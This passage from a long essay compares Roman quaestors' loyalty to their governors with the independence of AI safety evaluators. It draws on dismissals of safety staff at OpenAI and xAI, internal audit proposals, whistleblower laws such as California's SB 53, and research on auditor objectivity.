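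In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and offered to arrange a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had gone to the internal reviewers too late.

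Her position resembled an evaluator's because the dispute was over what she could write about a technology her employer was developing. But the paper mainly reviewed existing research and did not report tests of a model Google was about to release.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He says the leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had earlier sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

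Tech Brew (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and had raised concerns about child exploitation.

All three had criticised something their company was doing, and in each case the company gave another reason for the departure. The criticism and the stated reason may both have contributed. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic will look harder for misconduct and may find some, just as Cotta may have had both a dishonest quaestor and something of his own to hide. Outsiders could judge these cases better if they knew how the company treated uncritical employees who had done the same thing, but they seldom have that information.

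### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed or split up at least four teams with safety duties since 2024. The first was Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research.

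In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who had led that work, was leaving by choice, and was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose seven members were supposed to keep AI development true to the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity. According to Tech Brew, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up", and he took the new title of chief futurist. That summer OpenAI split up the Preparedness team.

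Only the Preparedness team had testing for catastrophic risks as a central part of its job, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI split it up because of a test result.

Breaking up a separate safety team and seating its members with the engineers can make sense. They hear about problems earlier, and a product manager may find it harder to ignore a colleague at the next desk than a memo from another department. But they may then report to the manager whose release they have to criticise. They also lose the protection of a group, since a company can more easily blame a finding on one awkward employee than on six people who all signed it.

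The blog Future Humanism describes the end of the Superalignment and mission alignment teams and the departure of Zoe Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, as an "increasingly grim pattern". Grouping these events can mislead, because closing a team is the company's decision and resigning is the employee's. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the global race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

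Neither man said his employer had forced him out, but resignations still affect who is left to run the tests. If the most worried employees keep leaving, managers may never need to dismiss one, and a count of dismissals would not show that the staff had changed.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim tested Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and lost his job in the week he was due to present his findings. He sued in June 2026. Most public information about his dismissal comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), in which his lawyers set out his allegations.

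Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software for collecting training data and studying models. In December xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of the founders. He says he started complaining that month about how little the company spent on safety. In June 2025 he and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, began testing Grok for political bias and for different treatment of racial groups. In July Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full time.

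Kim concluded that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, and Ba received a copy. Kim updated Musk on Friday 12 September and planned a presentation to the company's leaders for the following week. On Monday evening Ba took him to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out", and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the decision. A human resources employee then took Kim's laptop, cut off his access to the company's systems and escorted him out.

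If this is accurate, Ba punished Kim for a finding, but the threat of dismissal had not changed the finding, which Kim had reported to his manager, the lawyers and Musk. His dismissal could only affect later findings, by colleagues who had seen what happened to him. Kim says most of the safety team left after he was dismissed.

The timing supports Kim, and so does Hendrycks's remark to him that Ba kept changing the reason. Other parts of Kim's account leave room for doubt. He had complained for nine months without losing his job. By September the people at the top already had his findings, so dismissing him could not conceal them, though it could stop him from pressing for changes. Kim also says that Musk told him on the Friday that Ba could not name a single standard for evaluating xAI's models. If Ba heard about that conversation, he may have been angrier about the embarrassment than the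 test results.

Hendrycks is an important witness but not a neutral one, because he worked on the project and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that xAI and its owner SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Almost all of the evidence about Kim's case therefore comes from Kim, whereas most of the evidence about Oppius's probably comes from the governor who dismissed him.

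Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so Kim has to show that xAI had an unlawful one. His main claim relies on a state law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, therefore connect his warnings to particular statutes, including a federal law on weapons information and California's rules on unfair business practices. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help design a virus may have more difficulty identifying a violation, because a model can have a dangerous ability without its developer having broken any law. The evaluator might therefore be unprotected even if the result is accurate and alarming.

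Kim asks for lost pay, damages and legal costs but does not specifically ask for his job back, so winning would probably not return him to testing Grok.

He also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting (becoming his property). A quaestor had no such stake in his governor's success. An employee whose unvested shares are worth several years' salary may have a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the chance of dismissal is small.

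The threat of losing shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. When journalists revealed this, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and the provision should not have existed. The company released most former employees from the promise. Oppius, by contrast, could return to Rome and have Cicero attack his former governor in court.

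### An auditor who reports to the board

Kim could speak to Musk directly, but his manager could still dismiss him that Monday evening. Schuett proposes that AI developers create an internal audit function, with a head who normally reports to the board's audit committee. It would give employees a route to the board that avoids their managers. Executives would still tell the board how serious the risks were, and the head of audit would tell it how far to trust their account.

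Schuett suggests that auditors could check evaluations by asking why nobody had run a certain test, or by trying to predict later results from earlier ones to see how well the tests generalise. They could sit in on discussions of results and challenge interpretations that seemed too favourable. To find out whether the company was following its own safety policy, they could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.

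He also wants internal audit to be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not work for the research lead and could take the matter to the board. Because the auditors belong to the company, the engineer would not have to reveal confidential or dangerous information to outsiders.

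This route would be of little use if the chief executive could dismiss the head of audit, so under the IIA's professional standards the board should approve that person's appointment and removal. This protects the head of audit, but an evaluator's manager could still move the evaluator to other work. Auditors could help by reviewing every departure or transfer from a testing team and reading what the person had reported in the previous six months. They could do the same when the company closed a team, even if nobody had complained.

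Schuett acknowledges three main limits of internal audit. It would slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, for example, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. Senior managers could also gain informal influence over the auditors. And the benefits would depend on a few individuals, because not many people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

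There is evidence that managers pressure auditors. In a survey of about 500 heads of internal audit in North America, published by the IIA's research foundation in 2015, more than half said somebody had told them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and about half said somebody had told them not to audit a high-risk area. The survey does not show how many gave in, but it shows that pressure is common even in established companies, where many heads of audit already report to a board.

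A board may be unable to protect an auditor who depends on it, because its directors can lose their own positions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and some reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. After an outcry from staff and the public, he returned and most of those directors left. Schuett uses the episode to show how much a board needs independent information.

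A company would also have to decide who the auditors should be. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three arrangements:

| Who does the auditing | Main advantages | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the company, and secrets stay inside it | Outsiders may doubt them, and they may audit controls they helped design |
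| Employees with outside specialists | Outside expertise and more credibility | Responsibilities can become unclear |
| An outside firm | Quick to set up, and it looks independent | It needs the most access to secrets, and may also sell the company other services |

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. They suggest that staff who move from safety work into auditing wait for a cooling-off period before they audit anything they recently helped to design. This would keep them from reviewing their own recent work, but it would also keep the company's best-qualified people from auditing the work they know best.

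An outside firm could still lose its next contract over a harsh report. A head of audit who answers to the board can reduce that risk by choosing the firm and deciding whether to renew its contract, as long as the executives do not control the budget.

Audits may also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues write that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company on that schedule would release about three between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a minimum, with quicker reviews when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required safety approval. A quick review takes six to eight weeks. If a company dismissed an evaluator two weeks before a launch, the auditors would probably finish their review after the release, unless the board delayed the launch.

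Auditors also have to look beyond written policies. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents. In 2017 attackers got in through a known flaw it had not fixed. A written promise not to retaliate may be just as misleading, so an auditor would need to find out what happened to people who reported problems.

Developers may already need some arrangement of this kind. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of them have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage the most serious risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets the company decide whether internal audit does the checking, so signing it does not by itself give the board control over dismissals.

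### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect people based on what they report, whether or not their company has an internal auditor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes many internal evaluators.

A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's own requirements. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to prevent such reports, so it could not enforce an exit agreement like OpenAI's against an employee for making a report. The largest developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel and keep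 the person who used it informed about what the company is doing about the report.

The burden of proof helps employees when a company had mixed motives. The employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. California has a similar rule for claims under the older law that Kim is using. A company that discovered real misconduct only because it was looking for an excuse could still win if it showed that it would have dismissed an employee who had not criticized it for the same conduct.

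SB 53 leaves several gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A finding of racial bias like Kim's would probably fall short of that. An early result suggesting that a model was becoming dangerous might also fall short if the evaluator could not yet show a specific danger. The special protection does not extend to outside contractors or to employees who go to a journalist. If a company closed an evaluator's whole team, the evaluator would have to show that a protected report had contributed to the decision.

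In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, in some circumstances, go to court, where they could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay. Without such a federal law, an evaluator's protection depends partly on which state they work in.

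Grassley's bill, like SB 53, protects people who have something to report. An evaluator who loses access to a model before running the test may not have anything to report yet. Neither the bill nor SB 53 helps an evaluator who softens a result because they doubt the courts would protect them.

### Inspectors general and the thirty-day rule

US inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct in their own government agencies. The president can remove them, but by law must notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand and give a substantive, case-specific reason. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes what happened when the president ignored these requirements.

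On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Donald Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general by a two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, much as xAI later did with Kim. No public explanation linked any of the removals to a particular finding. The law requires a specific reason partly so that Congress can ask whether there was such a link.

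Eight of them sued in February, asking to go back to work. At a hearing in March, Judge Ana Reyes pointed out that the president could put them on leave immediately and remove them again after giving proper notice. But she was uncomfortable with letting him break the law without consequence.

On 24 September Reyes concluded that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to order the reinstatement of the inspectors general he had fired. A court normally grants such an order only to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not later compensate for. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm".

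Her reasoning shows a weakness in any rule that requires only notice. The law delayed removal by a month, so the inspectors general could clearly show that they had lost only a month. If compensation covered only that month, someone earning $240,000 a year would receive about $20,000. An AI company might willingly pay that to remove an evaluator before an important release.

But losing that month may harm the public more than it harms the official. An inspector general could use the time to finish a report, brief Congress or hand over evidence to a successor, and an AI evaluator could use it to finish testing a model. Reyes had to consider the public interest too, but it is hard to prove that a particular month of work would have uncovered something important.

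Advance notice would have given Congress a chance to object to the removals, but not the power to block them. In February, senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general, but by May Trump had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies.

Reyes left open whether the inspectors general might have other legal remedies and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". The decision overturned a 1935 precedent, but it does not obviously settle the inspectors general's case, because their statute requires notice and an explanation without restricting the president's reasons for removal.

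On 20 July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next round of arguments. The inspectors general had still won no remedy almost eighteen months after the dismissals. An AI company that released a major model every 110 days would have released about five in that time.

*Judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in October, District Judge Jesse Furman upheld the Civil Service Reform Act's limits on dismissing civil servants. The administration had argued that the act takes away some of the president's constitutional powers. Furman wrote that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system".

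Limiting dismissals at a private company does not raise the constitutional problem, because it does not restrict the president's powers. A state could pass a law on the dismissal of AI evaluators, or a company could adopt its own rule. But a rule that required only notice would have the same weakness as the one for inspectors general. The board would need the power to refuse a dismissal, and the evaluator would have to keep their job and access until the board decided. A lawsuit after the dismissal would take too long to affect the release.

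There would have to be exceptions, because no company should have to let somebody it suspects of stealing a model keep their access for another month. It could suspend the evaluator at once, but hold the release until a colleague had finished the tests and the board had read the results and the reason for the suspension. The board would have to consent to transfers, budget cuts and team closures as well as dismissals, because a chief executive could otherwise get rid of an evaluator by abolishing the job.

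## Loyalty, shared responsibility and career

In 70 BC Quintus Caecilius, who had been Verres's quaestor in Sicily, wanted to prosecute Verres in the extortion court. Cicero wanted the case too, so a jury had to choose between them. Cicero argued that Caecilius's service under Verres disqualified him, because he owed Verres loyalty and had shared in some of his crimes. Both objections applied even though Caecilius's term was over and Verres could no longer dismiss him, so a rule against dismissal would not have removed them.

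### In the place of a parent

In *Divinatio in Q. Caecilium*, Cicero told the jurors that by ancestral custom a governor stood "in the place of a parent" to his quaestor. He said he could think of no better reason for friendship than drawing the same lot, serving in the same province and sharing the same public duty. Even a quaestor whom the governor had wronged, he argued, would earn more credit by bearing the injury than by avenging it.

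Cicero named three former quaestors whom juries had refused permission to prosecute their superiors:

- Lucius Philo, who wanted to prosecute Gaius Servilius
- Marcus Aurelius Scaurus, who wanted to prosecute Lucius Flaccus
- Gnaeus Pompeius, who wanted to prosecute Titus Albucius

He said that none of the three was personally unworthy. The juries refused because they did not want to approve of anyone breaking such a bond, and no former quaestor had ever succeeded in such a request.

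The list is also evidence that the bond did not always keep quaestors loyal. Counting Caecilius, at least four former quaestors had wanted to prosecute the men they had served. Pompeius's case may not be about loyalty. The people of Sardinia had asked his rival, Gaius Julius, to prosecute Albucius, and the jury could have preferred Julius for that reason alone.

The bond obliged governors as well. *Some Minor Magistrates of the Roman Republic* (Swidzinski, 2009) describes how Marcus Antonius, a leading orator and the grandfather of Mark Antony, defended his former quaestor Gaius Norbanus in court. He apologised to the jury but cited the obligations of the office. Lucullus, who had been Sulla's quaestor, was the only member of his staff to stay with him when Sulla marched on Rome. Sulla later helped Lucullus's career, dedicated his memoirs to him and made him executor of his will. A young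 man with such a patron had plenty of reasons to protect him, even without the threat of dismissal.

A governor's loyalty had limits, even within a family. According to Swidzinski, Quintus Fabius Maximus Eburnus served as quaestor to his father-in-law, Publius Rupilius, in 132 BC and had to return to Rome after a humiliating defeat. Pina Polo and Díaz Fernández count Oppius as the only quaestor whom a governor dismissed, but if Rupilius sent Fabius home, Fabius may have been another. Nothing connects his return with his accounts, however.

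### Caecilius and the grain money

Cicero's second argument was that Caecilius could not accuse Verres fully without accusing himself. The translation of the whole speech published by Famous Trials includes three examples, all about grain.

Verres could require farmers to supply grain for his own granary. Instead of taking the grain, he demanded twelve sesterces a bushel when wheat was selling for two. Cicero said Caecilius had done the same in the same province at the same time. If Caecilius brought the charge, he would condemn himself, and if he left it out, Verres would escape one of the most serious charges against him.

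The Senate had also ordered Verres to buy grain from the Sicilians. Caecilius was in charge of the money, but the farmers did not receive all of it. Finally, contractors had taken cash from the cities instead of grain while he was quaestor, and Cicero said Caecilius could and should have stopped them.

According to Cicero, the Sicilians distrusted Caecilius. They suspected that he wanted the case so that he could remove from Sicily the documents that recorded both his quaestorship and Verres's government.

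Cicero claimed that a quaestor could largely prevent the theft of public money even if the governor was determined to take it. This is hard to reconcile with Polybius's picture of an obedient quaestor, though Caecilius may have had more freedom in a peaceful province. Cicero also had a reason to exaggerate, because the more power Caecilius had, the more guilt he shared.

Caecilius risked exposing himself to punishment, a more serious problem than the pride that may lead people to overlook mistakes when they review their own work. An AI evaluator could get into a similar position through a much smaller fault. Suppose an executive asks an evaluator to leave an unfinished test out of a report so that a launch can go ahead, and the evaluator agrees. Months later, the test turns out to have been important. The evaluator can't report the executive's request without admitting to having agreed to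 it, and each further report that leaves out the test makes the admission worse.

Rules against dismissal might not help much here, because most would still let a company dismiss an evaluator for misconduct. A company could instead promise not to punish evaluators who promptly corrected their own reports. That would make it easier to admit a first mistake, though some evaluators might take less care if they knew they could correct the report later. The promise would have to exclude deliberate falsification.

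Cicero said he had no objection to Caecilius, a compromised insider, giving information about crimes he had committed with Verres, if the law allowed it. He objected to Caecilius running the prosecution, because a prosecutor, unlike a witness, decides which charges to bring.

### How far to trust Cicero

Cicero was competing for the most important case of his career, and both of his arguments helped him win it. Caecilius's reply does not survive. Prag warns that historians need not accept everything Cicero says about the special bond in such a "rhetorically charged" speech.

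Cicero's personal allegations are the least reliable part of the speech. He accuses Caecilius of making up with Verres before leaving Sicily, and of having a brother who was still close to Verres. He also belittles the quarrel that Caecilius gave as his reason for prosecuting. Caecilius had confiscated and sold the property of a freedwoman named Agonis, and Verres made him give back the money. Cicero called this the most proper thing Verres ever did, but added that Verres then kept a large share of the money. Cicero also alleged that Verres's own advocate was openly asking the jury to choose Caecilius. If true, this is good evidence that Caecilius would have made a weak prosecutor, but nobody else reports it.

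Cicero's account of custom is probably more reliable, because his listeners knew the custom. The jurors were senators, many of whom had been quaestors, and some had governed provinces with quaestors under them. Cicero is unlikely to have compared a governor to a parent if he thought they would find it ridiculous. But former governors also had a selfish reason to agree that quaestors should not prosecute their superiors, so they may have upheld the rule in court more than quaestors followed it in the provinces. Verres, for example, had given evidence against his superior Dolabella.

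The jury chose Cicero, but perhaps not because of the bond. The Sicilians had asked for him, and he was a far more experienced speaker.

Pina Polo and Díaz Fernández write that a governor and his quaestor had to get on because a quarrel could endanger the province. The two men also needed some complicity, so that each could conceal whatever might damage their reputations. This mutual need explains their silence better than Cicero's comparison of the governor to a parent, because it applies even to men who disliked each other. It also means that a quaestor could seem loyal while mainly protecting himself.

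### Why a quaestor might keep his distance

A quaestor often spent only a year or two with his governor, and voters decided his next office. Pina Polo (2025), in *Cursus Honorum*, writes that young men in junior offices had to prove their skill if they wanted to rise, though family influence and political circumstances also mattered a lot. Swidzinski finds that 68 of the 175 known quaestors from 219 to 49 BC, or about 39%, became praetor. The true figure must be lower, since successful men were more likely to leave a record.

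Elections gave a quaestor some independence, because no governor could promote him to praetor. A reputation for mismanagement could also hurt him with voters. *How to be a Quaestor after Sulla* gives the example of the quaestor at Ostia, who could become unpopular if he handled the grain supply badly. But voters in Rome noticed a bread shortage more easily than honest accounts from Cilicia. A former governor could also speak for a candidate and bring his friends to vote, so a quaestor might still need his governor's support to win an election.

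The risk of prosecution was a stronger reason to keep honest records. According to Valerius Antias, a historian whom even Livy distrusted, a court in 187 BC convicted Lucius Scipio and his quaestor, Gaius Furius Aculeo, of embezzling money from Scipio's war against King Antiochus. Swidzinski nevertheless takes the story as a sign that quaestors could share the blame for a commander's thefts, and suggests that some turned against their superiors to save their own careers.

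How this risk affected a quaestor would have depended on what he had already done. If he had not taken part in a theft, he could protect himself by refusing and keeping a record. Once he had helped, such a record could convict him, so he had as much reason as the governor to hide it. According to Cicero, Caecilius had already helped.

### Tiberius Gracchus goes back for his accounts

In 137 BC Tiberius Gracchus, later famous for his land reforms, was quaestor to the consul Gaius Mancinus in a war against the Spanish city of Numantia. The Numantines trapped the army and let it go only after Tiberius had negotiated a treaty. They kept all the property in the Roman camp, including the ledgers of his official spending.

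Plutarch writes in *Life of Tiberius Gracchus* that the army was already well on its way when Tiberius turned back with three or four companions to ask the magistrates of Numantia for his tablets. Without them he could not account for his spending, and his enemies in Rome might use that against him. The Numantines invited him into the city, gave him a meal and returned the tablets. They also offered him anything else he wanted from the plunder, but he took only some incense for public sacrifices.

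Plutarch wrote more than two centuries later and admired Tiberius, so he may have embellished the details. If the story is broadly right, Tiberius risked his life for his accounts because he expected to answer for them personally. Keeping Mancinus happy would not have been enough, because Mancinus could not protect him from having to answer for them.

Tiberius escaped punishment without turning against his commander, Mancinus. Plutarch says he treated Mancinus with great respect throughout the disaster. The treaty caused outrage in Rome, and some people wanted to hand everyone who had taken part in it over to the enemy, as their ancestors had once done with generals, quaestors and military tribunes. The soldiers' families blamed Mancinus and credited Tiberius with saving the army. The people voted to deliver Mancinus to the Numantines, unarmed and in chains, but Plutarch reports that they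 spared the other officers for Tiberius's sake. Scipio Aemilianus, a relative of Tiberius and the most influential man in Rome, seems to have helped, so a quaestor without such connections might have fared worse.

AI evaluators rarely have accounts of their own to defend. A report on a model's dangers usually appears under the company's name, and an evaluator who softened a result would probably never have to explain it in public. A developer could ask lead evaluators to sign their findings and keep copies of the evidence, which would give them a personal reason to get the findings right. But a signature would also make it easier for executives to blame the evaluator for the executives' own decision.

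### Shares, friends and the company's mission

An evaluator who owns shares in the company has to weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of a scandal. Suppose the shares are worth $2 million, and reporting a dangerous flaw would delay a release and reduce their value by 3%, or $60,000. If the evaluator hid the flaw and it later caused a scandal, the shares would lose half their value, or $1 million. An evaluator who cared only about the shares would report the flaw if the chance of a scandal exceeded 6%.

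These figures are invented, but they show that owning shares does not always give an evaluator a reason to stay silent. An evaluator who expects to hold the shares for years has a reason to prevent a scandal, while one who can sell them soon after the launch has much less reason to. Shares also don't reflect how bad the worst accidents are, because their value can't fall below zero. An accident that bankrupts the company costs the evaluator $2 million whether it kills ten people or ten thousand. Paying evaluators in cash would avoid the problem, but a developer might then struggle to hire people who could get shares on other teams.

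Friendship can compromise an evaluator's independence as much as money can. An evaluator may have spent months working late with the engineers whose launch a bad result would delay. GAO lists familiarity as a threat to independence separately from undue influence, because people can be lenient with a friend even when the friend hasn't asked them to be.

Some evaluators also believe in the company's mission. One who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing alone may think that a false alarm would make the world more dangerous by helping less careful developers, and so may give the model the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear. The evaluator would do this sincerely, without any prompting from a manager. But belief in the mission can also make evaluators stricter, since many people join safety teams because they are afraid of what AI might do. The employees who told Mills anonymously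 that they feared executives would put profit before safety had evidently not let their shares or friendships decide their views.

The job market could make evaluators either timid or bold. The field is small, so an evaluator who annoyed one developer might keep meeting the same people. But people with rare skills can usually find another job. Devin Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety after xAI dismissed him, and Miles Brundage went from OpenAI to leading the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Both were already fairly senior, though, and a junior evaluator might not do as well.

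A reputation outside the company can help balance an evaluator's loyalty to it. Cicero told the jury that the safest prosecutor was one who feared for his reputation as much as the accused feared for his life and fortune. He said he would lose everything he had worked for if he handled the case badly, while Caecilius had no reputation to lose. The argument was self-serving, but it is sound if other people can see the work. Outsiders seldom see an internal evaluator's full report, so they can't give credit for a careful test or notice a missing one. Letting evaluators publish their methods, where that is safe, would give them more of a reputation to protect.

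### Auditors who expect to become managers

There is little direct evidence of how career hopes affect AI evaluators, but researchers have studied the question in internal auditors. Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) distinguishes career auditors, who stay and advance in the department, from people who join it for a fairly short time before being promoted into management elsewhere in the company.

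Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, ran an experiment to test whether 74 internal auditors would resist managers who wanted to record revenue aggressively, which could make the company look more successful than it was. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with the managers than auditors in a company that did not use internal audit as a training ground.

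The researchers also found that giving the board's audit committee more power made the auditors even less objective. This is a problem for proposals that rely on the board to protect evaluators. Auditors who saw a strong committee may have felt less need to resist the managers themselves, but the result could have other causes.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case about a major investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. The researchers varied whether the company used internal audit as a management training ground and whether the auditors reported to management or to the committee. The auditors assessed the risks and then recommended for or against the investment.

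| | Internal audit is a training ground | Internal audit is not a training ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the reporting line on risk assessments** | Auditors who reported to management were closer to management's view | No significant difference |
| **Recommendation on the investment** | More favourable, as management wanted | Less favourable |

Reporting to management noticeably affected auditors' risk assessments only when they had a prospect of joining management. This suggests that a developer might gain less by having its evaluators report to the board than by changing their career prospects. But Hoos and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. Reporting to the board seems to have helped with risk assessments but not with recommendations.

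Both experiments were small. If Hoos and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each of the four combinations had only about twenty auditors. The auditors were responding to a written case, with no real promotion at stake. Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'*, examined whether the first experiment captured the institutional details properly and whether an experiment was a suitable method. The effect may also vary between companies. *Do Management Training Grounds Reduce Internal Auditor Objectivity and External Auditor Reliance* (2020) reports that family control of a firm reduced the harm to auditors' objectivity.

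A quaestor resembled the auditors who were on their way into management, because the quaestorship was the first step towards governing a province. An ambitious quaestor could expect to have a quaestor of his own one day. He would then benefit from a custom that discouraged quaestors from accusing their governors, so he might support it even if he owed his present governor nothing.

An AI evaluator who hopes to run a product team has a similar reason to be seen as someone who helps launches succeed. A developer could reduce this temptation by creating senior, well-paid posts within evaluation, so that good evaluators would not have to leave testing to advance. It could also make evaluators who leave wait a year or two before joining a team whose model they had tested. The drawback is that a former evaluator may help a product team build safer models, and the wait would delay that help.

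### Does loyalty give insiders better access?

People often share information more freely with a colleague they trust than with someone they expect to accuse them. Cicero feared that Caldus might become a spy if he felt insulted, and a governor with a hostile quaestor could keep him away from important conversations. An engineer might tell a friendly evaluator about a worrying result over lunch but say nothing to an outside auditor.

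Managers may also be more willing to act on advice from someone they regard as one of their own, and an accurate warning does little good if everyone ignores it. In a survey of 355 heads of internal audit, respondents thought that senior managers were more likely to use recommendations from auditors in a training-ground department than from other auditors. The survey did not measure what managers did, and managers might simply have found those recommendations more agreeable. Journal of Accountancy notes that time in internal audit can benefit both a future leader and the company, provided there are safeguards, such as not letting a new head of audit examine the department they have just left.

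These advantages help insiders find things out and get managers to listen, but they do not make insiders more willing to report what they know. Caecilius had better access to the grain money than almost anyone else in Sicily, and according to Cicero, that access was why he could not bring the charge.

A developer can draw on what insiders know, as it can with the builders of a safeguard, but leave the finding to someone who is not hoping for a job on the product team. That person would depend on the insiders to be candid and would need enough technical knowledge to notice when they were holding something back.

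## A second record and an outside reader

A quaestor could expose his governor without intending to. Each man submitted accounts, and when money passed between them, a payment in one man's books should have matched a receipt in the other's. The quaestor might be too frightened, too loyal or too compromised to accuse anyone, but a prosecutor who obtained both sets of books could still find a discrepancy. This safeguard depended on each man keeping his own record and somebody outside the province reading both.

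### Verres's books and Dolabella's

Cicero treats separate accounts as normal practice in *In C. Verrem*. Verres had not submitted the accounts of his governorship of Sicily, although a Senate decree required them as soon as he left office. He said he was waiting for his quaestors. Cicero replied that a governor and his quaestor could each submit accounts without the other, and that Hortensius, who was defending Verres, had once done so himself. Neither man could therefore keep the other's account from the treasury by withholding his own.

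Verres's earlier service under Dolabella in Cilicia provides the best example of what a comparison could reveal. Cicero points to three differences between Verres's books and Dolabella's.

The first is the 435,000 sesterces that Verres recorded paying and Dolabella did not record receiving. Verres may have kept the money and invented a payment to cover it, or Dolabella may have taken it and left it out of his books. Comparing the two men's books proves that at least one set was wrong, but not which. A commentator quoted in the 1903 English translation makes this objection and adds that a court had already convicted Dolabella of extortion.

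The second difference, of 232,000 sesterces, concerns money that Verres received. In the translation, Verres recorded receiving more than Dolabella said he had received. That would be odd for a thief, who would then have to account for the extra money. Cicero's argument makes more sense if Verres left out 232,000 sesterces that Dolabella said Verres had received. Scholars have long suspected that copyists damaged the text here.

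The direction affects how much money was missing. If Dolabella's figures were right, Verres should have had 435,000 sesterces more than his books showed, based on the first entry alone. That gap grows to 667,000 if Verres also left out 232,000 in receipts, and shrinks to 203,000 if he recorded 232,000 too much.

The third difference concerns grain. Dolabella's books recorded 1,800,000 sesterces. Cicero says only that Verres had "quite a different entry", so nobody can calculate the gap.

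Cicero promised witnesses for at least one other payment, of 1,400,000 sesterces, that he said Verres had made at Athens. He needed them because two sets of books can show where to look without showing who took the money.

### Waiting for Dolabella's conviction

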